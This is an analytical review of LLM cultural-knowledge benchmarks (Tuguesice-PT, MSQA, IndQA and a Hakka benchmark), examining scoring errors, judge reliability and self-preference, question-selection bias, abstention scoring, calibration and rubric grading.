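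The argument has some force because models can know a culture and still fail to use that knowledge, a weakness that a test naming the country would miss. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models conversations containing hints about the user's country, such as the name of a French shop, and then asked them for a temperature, distance or price. The best model in each family identified the country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two. But the models were much less reliable at answering in that country's units. Most did far better when the researchers told them to work out the user's background first.

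In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions that did not name a country, such as the emergency phone number and the legal drinking age, in 12 languages. In languages other than English, about 50% of the replies included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected from overlap between American and local answers. Among countries that share a language, models favoured those with larger populations, including Brazil, which is a concern for smaller countries such as Portugal.

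Mor-Lan and colleagues also record which country each answer fits. Tuguesice-PT marks answers only as right or wrong, so a model that gives the Brazilian answer scores zero, the same as one that gives a made-up answer. Recording the Brazilian answers would make the benchmark a much better measure of which country a model assumes by default, and its rules already require those answers to differ from the Portuguese ones.

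The case against rewarding models for assuming Portugal by default is that only around 10 million of the more than 250 million Portuguese speakers live there. Words such as *autocarro* can identify a European speaker, but "Qual é a capital?" ("What is the capital?") is written the same way in Lisbon, São Paulo and Luanda. A model that always assumed Portugal would do better on Tuguesice-PT but give most Portuguese speakers the wrong answer.

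In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) found a similar problem with legal and administrative questions in English and Chinese. When they told seven models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the replies to English questions assumed American rules and 53.3% of the replies to Chinese questions assumed China's. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance could get a fluent answer about the wrong country's system. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location or say which country an answer applies to, but a model that asked for the country on Tuguesice-PT would score zero.

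A Portuguese default makes sense for a model built for Portugal, such as one that a Lisbon council uses to answer residents' questions. For a general chatbot, it would be fairer to include a natural hint, as Miao and colleagues do, and check whether the model uses it. In either case, it helps to report scores with and without the country named, to separate a wrong default from missing knowledge. The council could fix a wrong default by adding a sentence to the model's instructions, but that wouldn't help a model that doesn't know the answers.

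### Marking and access

Any reply that contains the stored answer passes, so an answer about the wrong country can be marked correct. One of the accepted examples asks how many World Cups the national football team has won, and for Portugal the answer is none. If the key stores "0", a reply that lists the years of Brazil's titles passes because "1970" contains a zero, while the correct reply "nenhum" ("none") fails. Hedged replies that list several countries' answers also pass, which gives models that tend to write them an advantage over models that pick one country or ask which one is meant.

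Branco and colleagues limited replies to 64 tokens, which would cut off some of the longer lists. They also ran compressed versions of the open models to save computing power, and switched off Gemini's reasoning. The scores may therefore understate what these models could do. Much stronger models have also come out since.

To keep the questions out of training data, the researchers share both datasets only with people who request them and give a reason. This should protect the tests from the contamination that affected BLEnD's public questions, but it also prevents most readers from checking how many questions have two defensible answers. Developers can submit open models to the *CLARIN-PT-LDB* ranking without seeing the questions. In April 2026, the ranking listed only five models, all from the original experiment, and showed only the scores they got without the instruction. Gervásio 70B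 was well ahead of Llama 70B, but the table didn't show that this lead disappears when the models are told the country.

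## MSQA: single-answer questions marked by another model

Tuguesice-PT's scorer can accept a wrong reply because a year in it contains the right digit. *MSQA*, published in July 2026 by researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance and elsewhere, also has a fixed answer key, but a second language model compares each reply with the key.

MSQA has 1,064 questions in 11 languages, with 151 in English, 150 in Chinese, and between 80 and 95 each in Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. Native speakers wrote the questions in the original language, using sources such as Japan's national library, the French government's legal database and regional web forums. Each question had to depend on a particular culture, be difficult for leading models, and have a single short answer that dated from 2023 or earlier and would never change.

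The questions cover five areas: history (261 questions), language and communication (220), cultural products and symbols (208), beliefs and knowledge systems (189), and social norms and customs (186). Some customs have exact rules, so questions about them can have a single answer. For example, one Malay question asks how many times mourners strike a gong at the end of a funeral among the Murut people of Borneo, first for a man and then for a woman.

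MSQA sorts its questions into 11 groups by language, not nation. The Portuguese questions cover both Brazilian history and embroidery in Portugal, and the English ones range from the Statue of Liberty to Māori English. A model's Portuguese score therefore can't show how well it knows Portugal, which is what Tuguesice-PT was designed to measure.

Some questions printed in the paper don't seem to have a single answer. One asks for the Brazilian idiom that expresses anger and irritation, but there are several, including *soltar fogo pelas ventas* ("to blow fire from the nostrils"). The researchers shortened the questions for printing, so the full question may be more specific.

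Another item contains an error that shortening can't explain. It asks when Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal, and the printed answer is 1916. The correct year is 1815, as in Acessaber's *A elevação do Brasil a reino Unido* (2026), a worksheet for Brazilian fifth-year pupils. The mistake may be only in the paper's table, but if it is also in the answer key, any model that gives the correct year will be marked wrong.

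### What the judge has to decide

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the stored answer and checks whether the reply contains it, even if worded differently. It should accept other names and spellings for the same thing and reject replies that contradict or omit the stored answer. It then reviews the rejected replies to separate wrong answers from those in which the model declined to answer or gave an incomplete answer.

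Judging a reply against a stored answer is much easier than judging it without one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two tasks on mathematics questions, where a program could check the results. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the program was 0.98 when it had the stored answer and 0.72 when it didn't. On science and general-knowledge questions, even a model with 4 billion parameters agreed with human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other.

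These results apply only to questions with one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions to meet that condition, and a larger share of the remaining questions were about science. A cultural benchmark with the same condition will probably lose many questions about ordinary habits.

Idioms are awkward for a judge that compares meanings. One question asks which Portuguese expression means a quiet person, and the stored answer is *o gato comeu sua língua* ("the cat ate your tongue"). Any other expression for a quiet person has much the same meaning, but the question requires that exact wording. The judge therefore has to distinguish questions that allow a paraphrase from those that don't.

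### How often the judge is right

Human reviewers checked 600 of the judge's decisions, 200 each on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They agreed with 98% of the decisions and disagreed with 12. Agreement ranged from 95.5% in Malay to 100% in Thai, a difference of only three replies out of the 66 or 67 checked in each language.

This result is better than research on judges in other languages might suggest. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), Fu and Liu tested five judges in 25 languages and found that agreement averaged only about 0.3 on a similar scale, with worse results for low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that researchers tended to trust judges too much and usually relied on just one. MSQA also relies on one judge, but it has human checks in nine languages.

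The type of question probably explains much of the difference. In the Persian study of BLEnD, which asked about everyday customs, a GPT-5 judge agreed with people on only 82.4% of replies. A judge can more easily tell whether a reply names the same festival as the key than whether it names an equally typical breakfast.

The check doesn't cover English or Chinese, which together make up 28% of the questions. It also tests only whether the judge was right to accept or reject a reply, not whether it correctly separated wrong answers from declined ones, a distinction that affects the main score.

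### When the judge is also the winner

Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the answers on MSQA and is also the highest-scoring model. Its main score was 68.7, 13 points ahead of GPT-5.5 in second place. This dual role would be a serious problem if Gemini were marking its own answers generously.

There is good evidence that judges favour their own answers on other tasks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names made little difference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found the bias even with criteria that a program could check. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass an answer that should have failed if it was their own. Providing a reference answer does not always remove the bias. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge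 Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), judges favoured their own image captions even when given reference captions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was among the stronger.

But a reply to MSQA is either right or wrong, while a caption can be better or worse in many ways. Chandak and colleagues found no sign of self-preference when models matched short answers to a key. MSQA's own check is consistent with this, since the judge was right on 98% of Gemini's replies, 98.5% of GPT-5.4's and 97.5% of Claude's.

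A sample of 200 can't rule out a small bias, because four errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. But even if the rate were 5% and every error were a wrong answer from Gemini that the judge accepted, Gemini's accuracy would fall from 67.9% to about 63%, still well ahead of GPT-5.5's 55.1%. Self-preference is therefore very unlikely to explain Gemini's overall lead.

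The result for Chinese is less secure. Gemini scored 56.8 and ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro scored 55.7, a difference of less than two questions, and nobody checked the judge's marking in Chinese. Even an unbiased judge could favour its own answers by accident, because it has to recognise other names for the right answer. Gemini will presumably accept any name it uses itself, but it might reject a local name that only Doubao uses. A second judge from another company would be an easy way to check for this.

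### Choosing questions that models get wrong

The researchers used models to make MSQA hard. Question writers could try their questions on commercial models before submitting them. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao then answered each question in five separate runs, and the researchers flagged for review any question answered correctly in more than three runs. People decided whether to rewrite each flagged question, replace it or move it to another difficulty level. They also assigned the final labels of easy, medium and hard.

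This procedure can make some models look worse than others that know just as much. For example, two models, A and B, might each know the answers to 60 of 100 draft questions, with 40 in common. If the researchers test the questions only on A and throw out half of the ones it knows, they remove 30 questions, of which B knows 20. Of the 70 left, A knows 30 (43%) and B knows 40 (57%), a gap of 14 points between two equally knowledgeable models.

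MSQA's selection was less severe, because people could keep a flagged question. But it still puts GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Doubao and probably their successors at a disadvantage to Google's and Anthropic's models, which weren't used in the selection. This may explain some of Gemini's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5. Most of the lead is probably real, since Gemini models also lead the Polish benchmark, whose questions weren't selected this way.

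The same procedure also lets faulty questions through. If the key gives 1916 as the year Brazil became a united kingdom, every good model will be marked wrong and the question will look hard. The reviewers looked for one or two extra sources for each answer, which should catch most such errors but may have missed this one.

MSQA's easy questions cover things that most people in a culture know, its medium questions cover regional details, and its hard questions cover obscure institutions, history, language or folklore. One of the printed questions asks in which city and on what date the first congress of doctors employed by the local councils of Tver province opened (Tver, 7 June 1871). A Russian can know Russian culture well without knowing this. The researchers accept this and describe the hard questions as a stress test that doesn't reflect how common or important the knowledge is.

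Eight representative models averaged 54.7 on the easy and medium questions combined and 38.9 on the hard ones. Some of that drop follows from the difficulty labels, because people assigned them partly using the results of the test runs. MSQA has no independent measure of difficulty like the pupils' results for the Polish examinations.

The mix of difficulty levels also differs between languages. The Thai and Portuguese sets have more easy questions, and the Japanese set has more hard ones about history and belief. Gemini's scores of 71.0 in Thai and 52.8 in Japanese therefore don't show that its knowledge of Thailand is better than its knowledge of Japan.

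### What a declined answer is worth

Most of the benchmarks covered so far give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know an answer. MSQA accounts for such admissions with a score called F, which combines the percentage of all questions the model got right with the percentage it got right among those it tried to answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 shows how this works. It got 39.5% of the questions right, declined 38.8% and got 21.7% wrong. It therefore attempted 61.2% of the questions and was right on 39.5/61.2, or 64.5%, of them. F is the harmonic mean of the two percentages:

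F = 2 × 39.5 × 64.5 / (39.5 + 64.5) = 49.0

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't get a high score by answering only the few questions it is sure about. The table gives the results for some of the 18 models in the first version of the paper. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Right when it tried (%) | F | Right minus wrong |
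|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 69.6 | 68.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 58.5 | 52.8 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 | 46.6 | 51.8 | 50.9 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 50.4 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 64.5 | 49.0 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 39.6 | 3.8 | 56.6 | 41.2 | 40.4 | −17.0 |

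Claude Opus 4.7 ranks sixth of the 18 models by F. Ranked by accuracy alone, it would be 12th, just behind Qwen3.5-Plus, although Qwen gave more than twice as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracted as many points as a right one added, Claude would be second. Gemini is first by all three measures.

A little algebra shows how F treats a declined question. If *c* is the share of questions that a model gets right and *d* the share it declines, the formula simplifies to

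F = *c* / (1 − *d*/2)

Declining a question therefore has the same effect as removing half of it from the test, which is a fairly mild reward. Guessing raises F whenever the model's chance of being right is more than half its current F, a threshold of about 25% for Claude Opus 4.7. If the score were right answers minus wrong ones, guessing would help only when that chance was above 50%.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. A wrong guess in a pub quiz does no harm. But in one of the paper's examples, an assistant recommends twelve roses for a Russian birthday, although Russians associate even numbers of flowers with funerals. Someone about to buy the roses would much rather hear that the assistant isn't sure.

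Declined answers may also explain why Claude Opus 4.7 scored much lower than the older Claude Opus 4.6 in Chinese (11.3 vs. 43.9), Thai (16.9 vs. 51.0) and Russian (30.8 vs. 59.0). The researchers take this as a sign that a capable model can have very uneven cultural coverage. But it would be odd for a new version to lose most of its knowledge of China and Thailand while improving by 17 points in Portuguese.

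The F scores by language don't separate declined questions from wrong answers, but the totals allow a rough check. If Claude was right on about 64% of its attempts in every language, it would have had to decline about 90% of the Chinese questions, 85% of the Thai ones and 68% of the Russian ones to get those scores. That is about 280 questions, well below the 413 or so it declined in total. The low scores could therefore come almost entirely from Claude declining to answer in those languages rather than from wrong answers.

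### Newer models and local ones

The July 17 version of the paper covers 21 models. The best of the additions, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro, has an F of 50.4, about the same as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4. The average margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, so the order of these models means little. The latest models as of December 2026 are considerably stronger than any of the 21, so Gemini's 68.7 doesn't show the limit of what models can do.

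Scores on other factual tests are only a rough guide to how models do on MSQA. Among the models the researchers compared on several tests, a version of Qwen3.5-Plus came second on both SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart but eighth on MSQA. GPT-5.2 came seventh on SimpleQA but third on MSQA.

MSQA argues that a model's knowledge depends on how much local text it has learned from. It compares two small models of the same size on its 84 French questions. CroissantLLM, which is oriented towards French, answered 11 correctly (13.1%), and the general model Qwen3 answered 3 (3.6%). The explanation is plausible, and the large gain from Basque training on BertaQA supports it, but 84 questions is a small sample.

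### Right once, wrong the next time

Each model answered the whole test five times, and its total score typically varied by only 0.83 points between runs. Ranking the models from a single run gave almost the same order as ranking them from all five (a correlation of 0.976).

Individual answers are less stable than the totals, because changes from right to wrong tend to cancel out changes from wrong to right. The variation in the totals can be used to estimate how often answers change between runs. If a model has a chance *q* of answering a question correctly, that question contributes *q*(1 − *q*) to the variance of the number right, and two runs will differ on it with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A variation of 0.83 points over 1,064 questions implies an average *q*(1 − *q*) of about 0.0083² × 1,064, or 0.073, so two runs should differ on about 15% of questions. The published margin of error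 suggests slightly more, closer to 20%.

This is a lot of unstable answers, but far fewer than pure chance would produce. If a model scoring 42% had a 42% chance of getting each question right, two runs would disagree on about 49% of the questions. Most of a model's score seems to come from questions it gets right nearly every time.

The researchers make the instability look larger by sampling up to 32 replies to each question. They report a "best" score, which counts a question as right if any reply is right, and a "worst" score, which counts it as wrong if any reply is wrong. They find a wide gap between the two and conclude that models often give the right answer without reliably knowing it.

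With 32 tries, however, a wide gap is almost inevitable. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right at least once 97% of the time. A model with a 95% chance will get it right all 32 times only 19% of the time, though few people would say it doesn't know the answer.

How the researchers chose the questions probably adds to the instability. A question that GPT-5 always answered correctly would be flagged, while one it answered correctly half the time usually would not. The finished test should therefore have fewer questions that those models answer reliably, and relatively more that they answer correctly only some of the time.

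### When a model "knows" a fact

If a model names the right festival in three runs out of five, it's unclear whether the model knows the answer. A guess is unlikely to name an obscure festival even once, so the model must have learned something about it. But a user sees only one reply and has a 40% chance of getting a wrong one.

For the user, the average over several runs is the fairest measure because it estimates the chance that a single reply is right. A developer would also benefit from knowing how many questions the model gets right in all five runs, in some of them and in none. An average of 40% could come from a model that always gets the same 40% of questions right, or from one that gets most questions right only some of the time. More training on local text is the obvious remedy for a fact the model never produces, but a fact it produces half the time may need only a better prompt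 or a vote among several replies.

Tanwar and colleagues argue that a culturally literate model should answer questions about a nation consistently in every language it covers. By that standard, a model has only partial knowledge of a Thai mourning custom if it can answer questions about it in Thai but not in English. In one of MSQA's experiments, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, so some questions were apparently easier to answer in English than in the language of the culture.

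That result is a little surprising, because the researchers found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Models may have learned the facts in one language and used them in another, as Latxa did with Basque. The researchers acknowledge that their search may also have missed some English sources.

### Confidence and web search

Unstable knowledge would do less harm if models' answers came with warnings. The researchers asked models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, then grouped the answers by confidence. The calibration error is the average difference between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right, weighted by group size. It would be zero if the two matched in every group, so that, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence were right.

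Most models were badly overconfident. When they reported more than 90% confidence, they were typically right only 20% to 50% of the time. The calibration error was 68.2 points for Qwen3-Next, 58.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 had the lowest error, 34.1 points, which the researchers call reasonable.

Gemini's overconfidence figure is hard to reconcile with its main result of 67.9% accuracy. At that accuracy, a model can't be overconfident by more than 32.1 points on average, even if it always reports 100% confidence. Gemini must have scored lower in this experiment or reported too little confidence in some of its correct answers. The general finding doesn't depend on the exact figure, but it would be wrong to combine that figure with the scores in the table.

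People who write trivia questions like ones with a tempting wrong answer, and a test that favours questions that models get wrong will contain more of these. Models are therefore probably better calibrated on ordinary questions about a culture than on the questions in such a test.

Several models improved only modestly, or not at all, when the researchers gave them the same web search results before they answered. GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. DeepSeek scored 39.0% on the main test, so this experiment must have used different questions or conditions, and only the gains are worth comparing. Gemini wasn't included because the researchers couldn't connect it to the search system.

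Search had a much larger effect on OpenStellarTeam's *Chinese SimpleQA*, an earlier test of general knowledge in Chinese, where it cut the gap between GPT-4o and a 3-billion-parameter model from 42.4 points to 9.3. The MSQA researchers attribute the weaker effect on their test to local sources that search engines index poorly and to models that fail to use what the search finds. Both explanations are likely, but every MSQA question came with at least one web source, so the answers were online when the annotators wrote the questions. A model that could search several times, in the local language and with search terms it chose itself, might find many more of those answers than one limited to a single set of results.

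## Open questions graded by expert rubrics

MSQA includes a question about how many times mourners strike a gong at a Murut funeral. A model could answer correctly and still give a visitor bad advice about how to behave there. Several research groups argue that tests with a single right answer to each question reduce culture to this kind of trivia. The main alternative is to ask open questions and grade the replies with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A reply can then include reasons and more than one view of a custom, but someone still has to choose the criteria.

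### The case against trivia

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) criticises what it calls the "trivia-centered paradigm", largely because it ignores how people talk to each other. Koreans often begin an email to a superior with a remark about the season or the weather. A model that leaves this out has made a cultural mistake even if every fact in the email is right. The paper also cites a Korean user who thought of ChatGPT as an assistant and felt a bit offended when it suddenly used informal speech. A scorer that only checks for a stored answer would miss both problems.

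Zhou and colleagues object that culture is something people do, not a collection of facts. They describe an exchange between two Latina high-school students from rival gangs. One asks in Spanish what the other is looking at, and the other replies in English that the first girl's Spanish isn't good enough to use with her. Both girls treat Spanish as a sign of who is really Mexican, though neither states a fact about Mexican culture.

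They also argue that datasets built from what people write about a culture mostly collect stereotypes. For example, the habit of saying "pop" for a fizzy drink in the American Midwest is different from the knowledge that Midwesterners say it, and the reputation can outlast the habit. This is a good reason to distrust customs collected automatically from the web. It is a weaker objection to BLEnD, which asked people about their own countries, though they can repeat stereotypes too.

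AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 benchmarks and found that most treat culture as a set of facts or as opinions that a survey can measure. They object to treating each country as a single culture, letting a few annotators speak for a whole group, and asking about norms without their history or setting. They want benchmarks to keep annotators' disagreements and reasons in the data instead of replacing them with a majority answer.

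Their ratings of individual benchmarks are less convincing. They don't list BLEnD or CulturalBench among the benchmarks that assume consensus. But BLEnD's multiple-choice key uses the answer with the most votes, and CulturalBench drops any question on which fewer than four of five people agree.

Some of the evidence against fixed options comes from tests of values. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) found that changing the order of the choices in value surveys made models' answers inconsistent, and that models matched a culture's values better when they could answer freely. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan and Casper, 2025) found similar instability. As Oh and colleagues summarise it, changing a prompt's style without changing its meaning can shift a model's opinions as much as asking it to take a particular culture's perspective. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation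 of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* describes a newer method of looking for values in models' longer writing instead.

These results are a strong argument against using one survey prompt to measure a model's values. They matter less for tests of knowledge. The order of the options can affect answers to factual questions too, but a short-answer test avoids that problem and can still have an answer key.

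### Why facts still matter

Oh and colleagues accept that knowing cultural facts matters. Mosolova and Seddah cite this criticism and reply that facts about films, songs and events are part of everyday culture, since people learn them from the media, school and public life.

The best defence of factual tests is that cultural competence requires knowledge, even though knowledge isn't enough. A model that doesn't know that Russians associate even numbers of flowers with funerals can't give good advice about a birthday bouquet. A low score on facts that users need is therefore clear evidence of a problem, but a high score is weaker evidence of competence because models don't always use what they know. Miao and colleagues, for example, found that models could identify a user's country and still answer in the wrong units.

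Facts are also easy for outsiders to check, and many faults of factual tests have known remedies. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, 2025) argues that researchers can improve multiple-choice tests with methods from education, such as scoring that discourages guessing and better rules for writing questions.

Zhou and colleagues suggest adapting a particular application to its users, a more modest goal than general cultural competence. One of their examples is a shopping agent that must not buy food that breaks a religious dietary law. A list of forbidden ingredients would be a sensible test for that agent. In a health chatbot, how well users understand medicine may matter more than their nationality, so a quiz about national customs would be of little use.

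### IndQA

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes one of the largest tests that do not grade each response against a single stored answer. The test has 2,278 questions, which 261 experts from across India wrote and reviewed. The questions are in 12 languages, including Tamil, Bengali, English and Hinglish, an everyday mixture of Hindi and English. They cover ten areas, from food and everyday life to law, religion and sport.

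Each question comes with an English translation, an ideal answer and a rubric. The rubric lists what a good answer should include or avoid, and gives each criterion points according to its importance. A model grader checks whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

OpenAI tested the questions on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and tested some of them on GPT-5 as well. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This was stricter than MSQA's procedure, which let people keep questions that the models had answered well.

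Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation company, reported these first results:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7 |
| Grok 4 | 28.5 |
| o3 (high reasoning setting) | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 20.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1 |

GPT-5 could have scored 34.9% by earning about a third of the points on every question, or full marks on about a third of the questions and none on the rest, so we can't tell from the score how many it answered correctly. OpenAI had also removed the questions that its models found easy, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5 knew only a third of what an educated Indian knows.

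The sampling margin on this score is at most about 2 points either way, so GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are level. OpenAI warns that the way it selected questions may disadvantage its own models, so GPT-5 might have led on the unfiltered questions. The selection can't explain why GPT-4o beat the older GPT-4 Turbo, because of these two models it disadvantaged only GPT-4o. But it may exaggerate GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o, since OpenAI used GPT-5 to filter only some of the questions.

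These models are now several generations old, and there is no common Indian test for tracking their successors. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the major Indian developers publish results on largely different benchmarks. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has its own set of tests, *Inspect India Evals* (2026), which also uses a model and rubrics to grade cultural knowledge. On the cultural questions, the Indian model Sarvam-M, with 24 billion parameters, outscored models with 32 billion.

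IndQA addresses some of the critics' objections. Its experts wrote about their own regions in their own languages, so the test doesn't treat India as a single culture. A rubric can also give points for the right level of politeness, which searching a reply for a stored answer can't do. But the experts OpenAI describes include a chess grandmaster, two professors and an actor with more than 750 films. Their idea of a good answer about everyday life may differ from that of a farmer or a shop assistant. The test also grades one reply at a time, so it can't show how a model would respond if the user objected.

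### Grading two answers about an empty place

The question of why Polish families lay an extra place at the table on Christmas Eve is hard to mark by checking for required words. In a hypothetical test, an expert writes a ten-point rubric for it, and two models reply in English.

Answer A is: "It is for an unexpected guest, because nobody should be alone on Christmas Eve."

Answer B is "It depends on the family. Many say it is for a stranger who might knock, and others say it is for a relative who has died, though few people really expect a stranger."

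| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an unexpected guest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions absent or dead relatives | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Connects the custom with hospitality | 2 | 2 | 0 or 2 |
| Avoids presenting one explanation as the only one | 2 | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **5 or 7** | **8 or 10** |

A key that required the word "guest" would mark A correct and B wrong, although B is the fuller answer. The rubric gives credit to both and also counts B's mention of a second explanation.

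But graders need to use judgement on two of the criteria. Answer A gives only one explanation without saying that it is the only one. A strict grader would give it no points for the last criterion, and a lenient one would give it two. Answer B mentions a stranger at the door but never says that Poles should welcome one, so graders could also disagree about the hospitality criterion.

The weights also depend on judgement. An expert whose family always spoke of a guest might give five points to that explanation and one point to the explanation about relatives. Answer A would then get 7 or 9 points and answer B would get 8 or 10, so two reasonable graders could disagree about which answer is better.

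The rubric is still a fixed key, though a longer and more flexible one. An answer that the place is for Christ, as some families say, gets no points for either explanation on the list. An answer that wrongly adds that the custom began under communism loses no points, because no criterion covers that mistake. And "I don't know" gets two points for not presenting one explanation as the only one, unless the expert requires an explanation for those points. Anyone writing a rubric needs to test it on bad answers as well as good ones.

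### How far graders agree

OpenAI's announcement doesn't include figures on how often the model grader agrees with the experts, or how often two experts agree with each other. This is a serious gap because every score depends on thousands of grading decisions. Oh et al. and AlKhamissi et al. both warn that a model's own cultural assumptions can affect how it grades.

The high agreement for MSQA's judge doesn't show that a model can decide whether a paragraph "connects the custom with hospitality". Pombal and colleagues found self-preference in rubric grading, and in the Arabic study even local people sometimes disagreed completely about open replies.

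Human graders don't solve the problem unless someone compares their scores. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a study of Indian languages written in Latin letters, three native speakers scored 72 test cases, with one speaker per language (Hindi, Telugu and Kannada). The researchers suggest that consistent patterns across the three sets of scores indicate a clear rubric. But they can't tell from this design whether a second Hindi speaker would have scored the same replies the same way.

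The formula for the Polish scorer's errors also works for a rubric if *p* is the share of available points that a reply deserves. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria a model meets and wrongly accepts 10% of those it doesn't. A model that deserves 30% would score 34%, and one that deserves 50% would score 50%, so the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 16. If the error rates are the same for every model, they shrink the differences between models but don't change their order. A grader that favors one model's style could change the order.

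A model grader also makes results harder to repeat. OpenAI plans to use IndQA to track improvement within a family of models over time. If it changes the grader, the same replies may get different scores, so it would have to regrade the old replies to make a fair comparison. The Polish benchmark avoids this problem because its rules always give the same reply the same mark.

Rubrics also cost more. With four criteria per question, as in the invented example, grading one model on IndQA would take 9,112 decisions. Using a model as the grader may be cheap, but experts first have to write an ideal answer and a separate rubric for each question, and that work would be a large expense for a small language community.

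The main drawback of expert rubrics is that they make countries harder to compare. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* could compare 33 language-culture pairs because its questions came from the same templates. IndQA's questions differ between languages, and OpenAI warns against using the scores to rank languages. Even with identical questions, Tamil experts might write stricter grading criteria than Punjabi experts.

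People from different countries also use rating scales differently. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters tended to choose the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. IndQA partly avoids this problem because its grader decides whether a reply meets a criterion instead of choosing a number from 1 to 5.

### Six levels of thinking, one answer key

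In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a benchmark about the Hakka, a minority in Taiwan with their own language, to test more than recall while keeping the advantages of a fixed key. They organised the questions by Bloom's taxonomy, which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues introduced in 1956 to help teachers plan lessons and tests. The version used here has six levels, from remembering a fact to creating something new.

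The researchers compiled a Hakka encyclopedia of 2,029 entries and took another 1,693 from a Taiwanese education ministry collection. They used prompts to generate 36,522 draft questions from this material. Experts reviewed and corrected the drafts, leaving 10,158 questions.

The questions at every level are multiple-choice with four options, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. Only the task changes between levels. For the creating level, a panel of experts decided in advance which option was the most innovative and culturally appropriate. A model therefore picks the experts' preferred design for an exhibition about Hakka heritage instead of designing one itself.

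Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, first from memory and then with a system that retrieved passages about Hakka culture. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

| Level | Example of a task | From memory (%) | With retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | Name the main Hakka settlements in Miaoli County | 71.6 | 94.3 |
| Understanding | Describe what is distinctive about Hakka cooking | 85.0 | 95.0 |
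| Applying | Use traditional Hakka clothing in modern fashion | 80.6 | 91.0 |
| Analysing | Compare Hakka opera with other Han Chinese theatre | 81.5 | 90.7 |
| Evaluating | Assess how the social status of the Hakka has changed | 85.3 | 90.8 |
| Creating | Design an art exhibition about Hakka heritage | 83.6 | 85.8 |

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that models are better at recall and understanding than at evaluation and creation holds only with retrieval. Without retrieval, all three models did worst on recall, and their average score was 12 points higher on creating. Models may well be more creative than they are knowledgeable about the Hakka, but a simpler explanation is that the creating questions are easier to answer without knowing much about them. For example, a model that has never read about Hakka art can still recognise a sensible plan for an exhibition.

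The effect of retrieval fits this explanation. It raised the average score by almost 23 points on recall but by only 2 on creating. The retrieved material included the encyclopedia behind many of the questions, so the models could often look up the facts they needed, but they couldn't look up which exhibition the panel liked best. Some of their remaining mistakes may just be differences of taste.

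The paper also describes models that recycled facts without offering new cultural perspectives. But the models had to return only the letters of their chosen options, which can't show whether a model has new ideas. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice restricts what models can express and may underestimate their creativity. They recommend open tasks with expert graders, which would bring back the problems of cost and agreement.

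An easier check would be to remove the word "Hakka" and other cultural clues from the creating questions and ask them again. If models still chose the experts' option more than 80% of the time, the questions would be testing general good sense rather than knowledge of Hakka culture.
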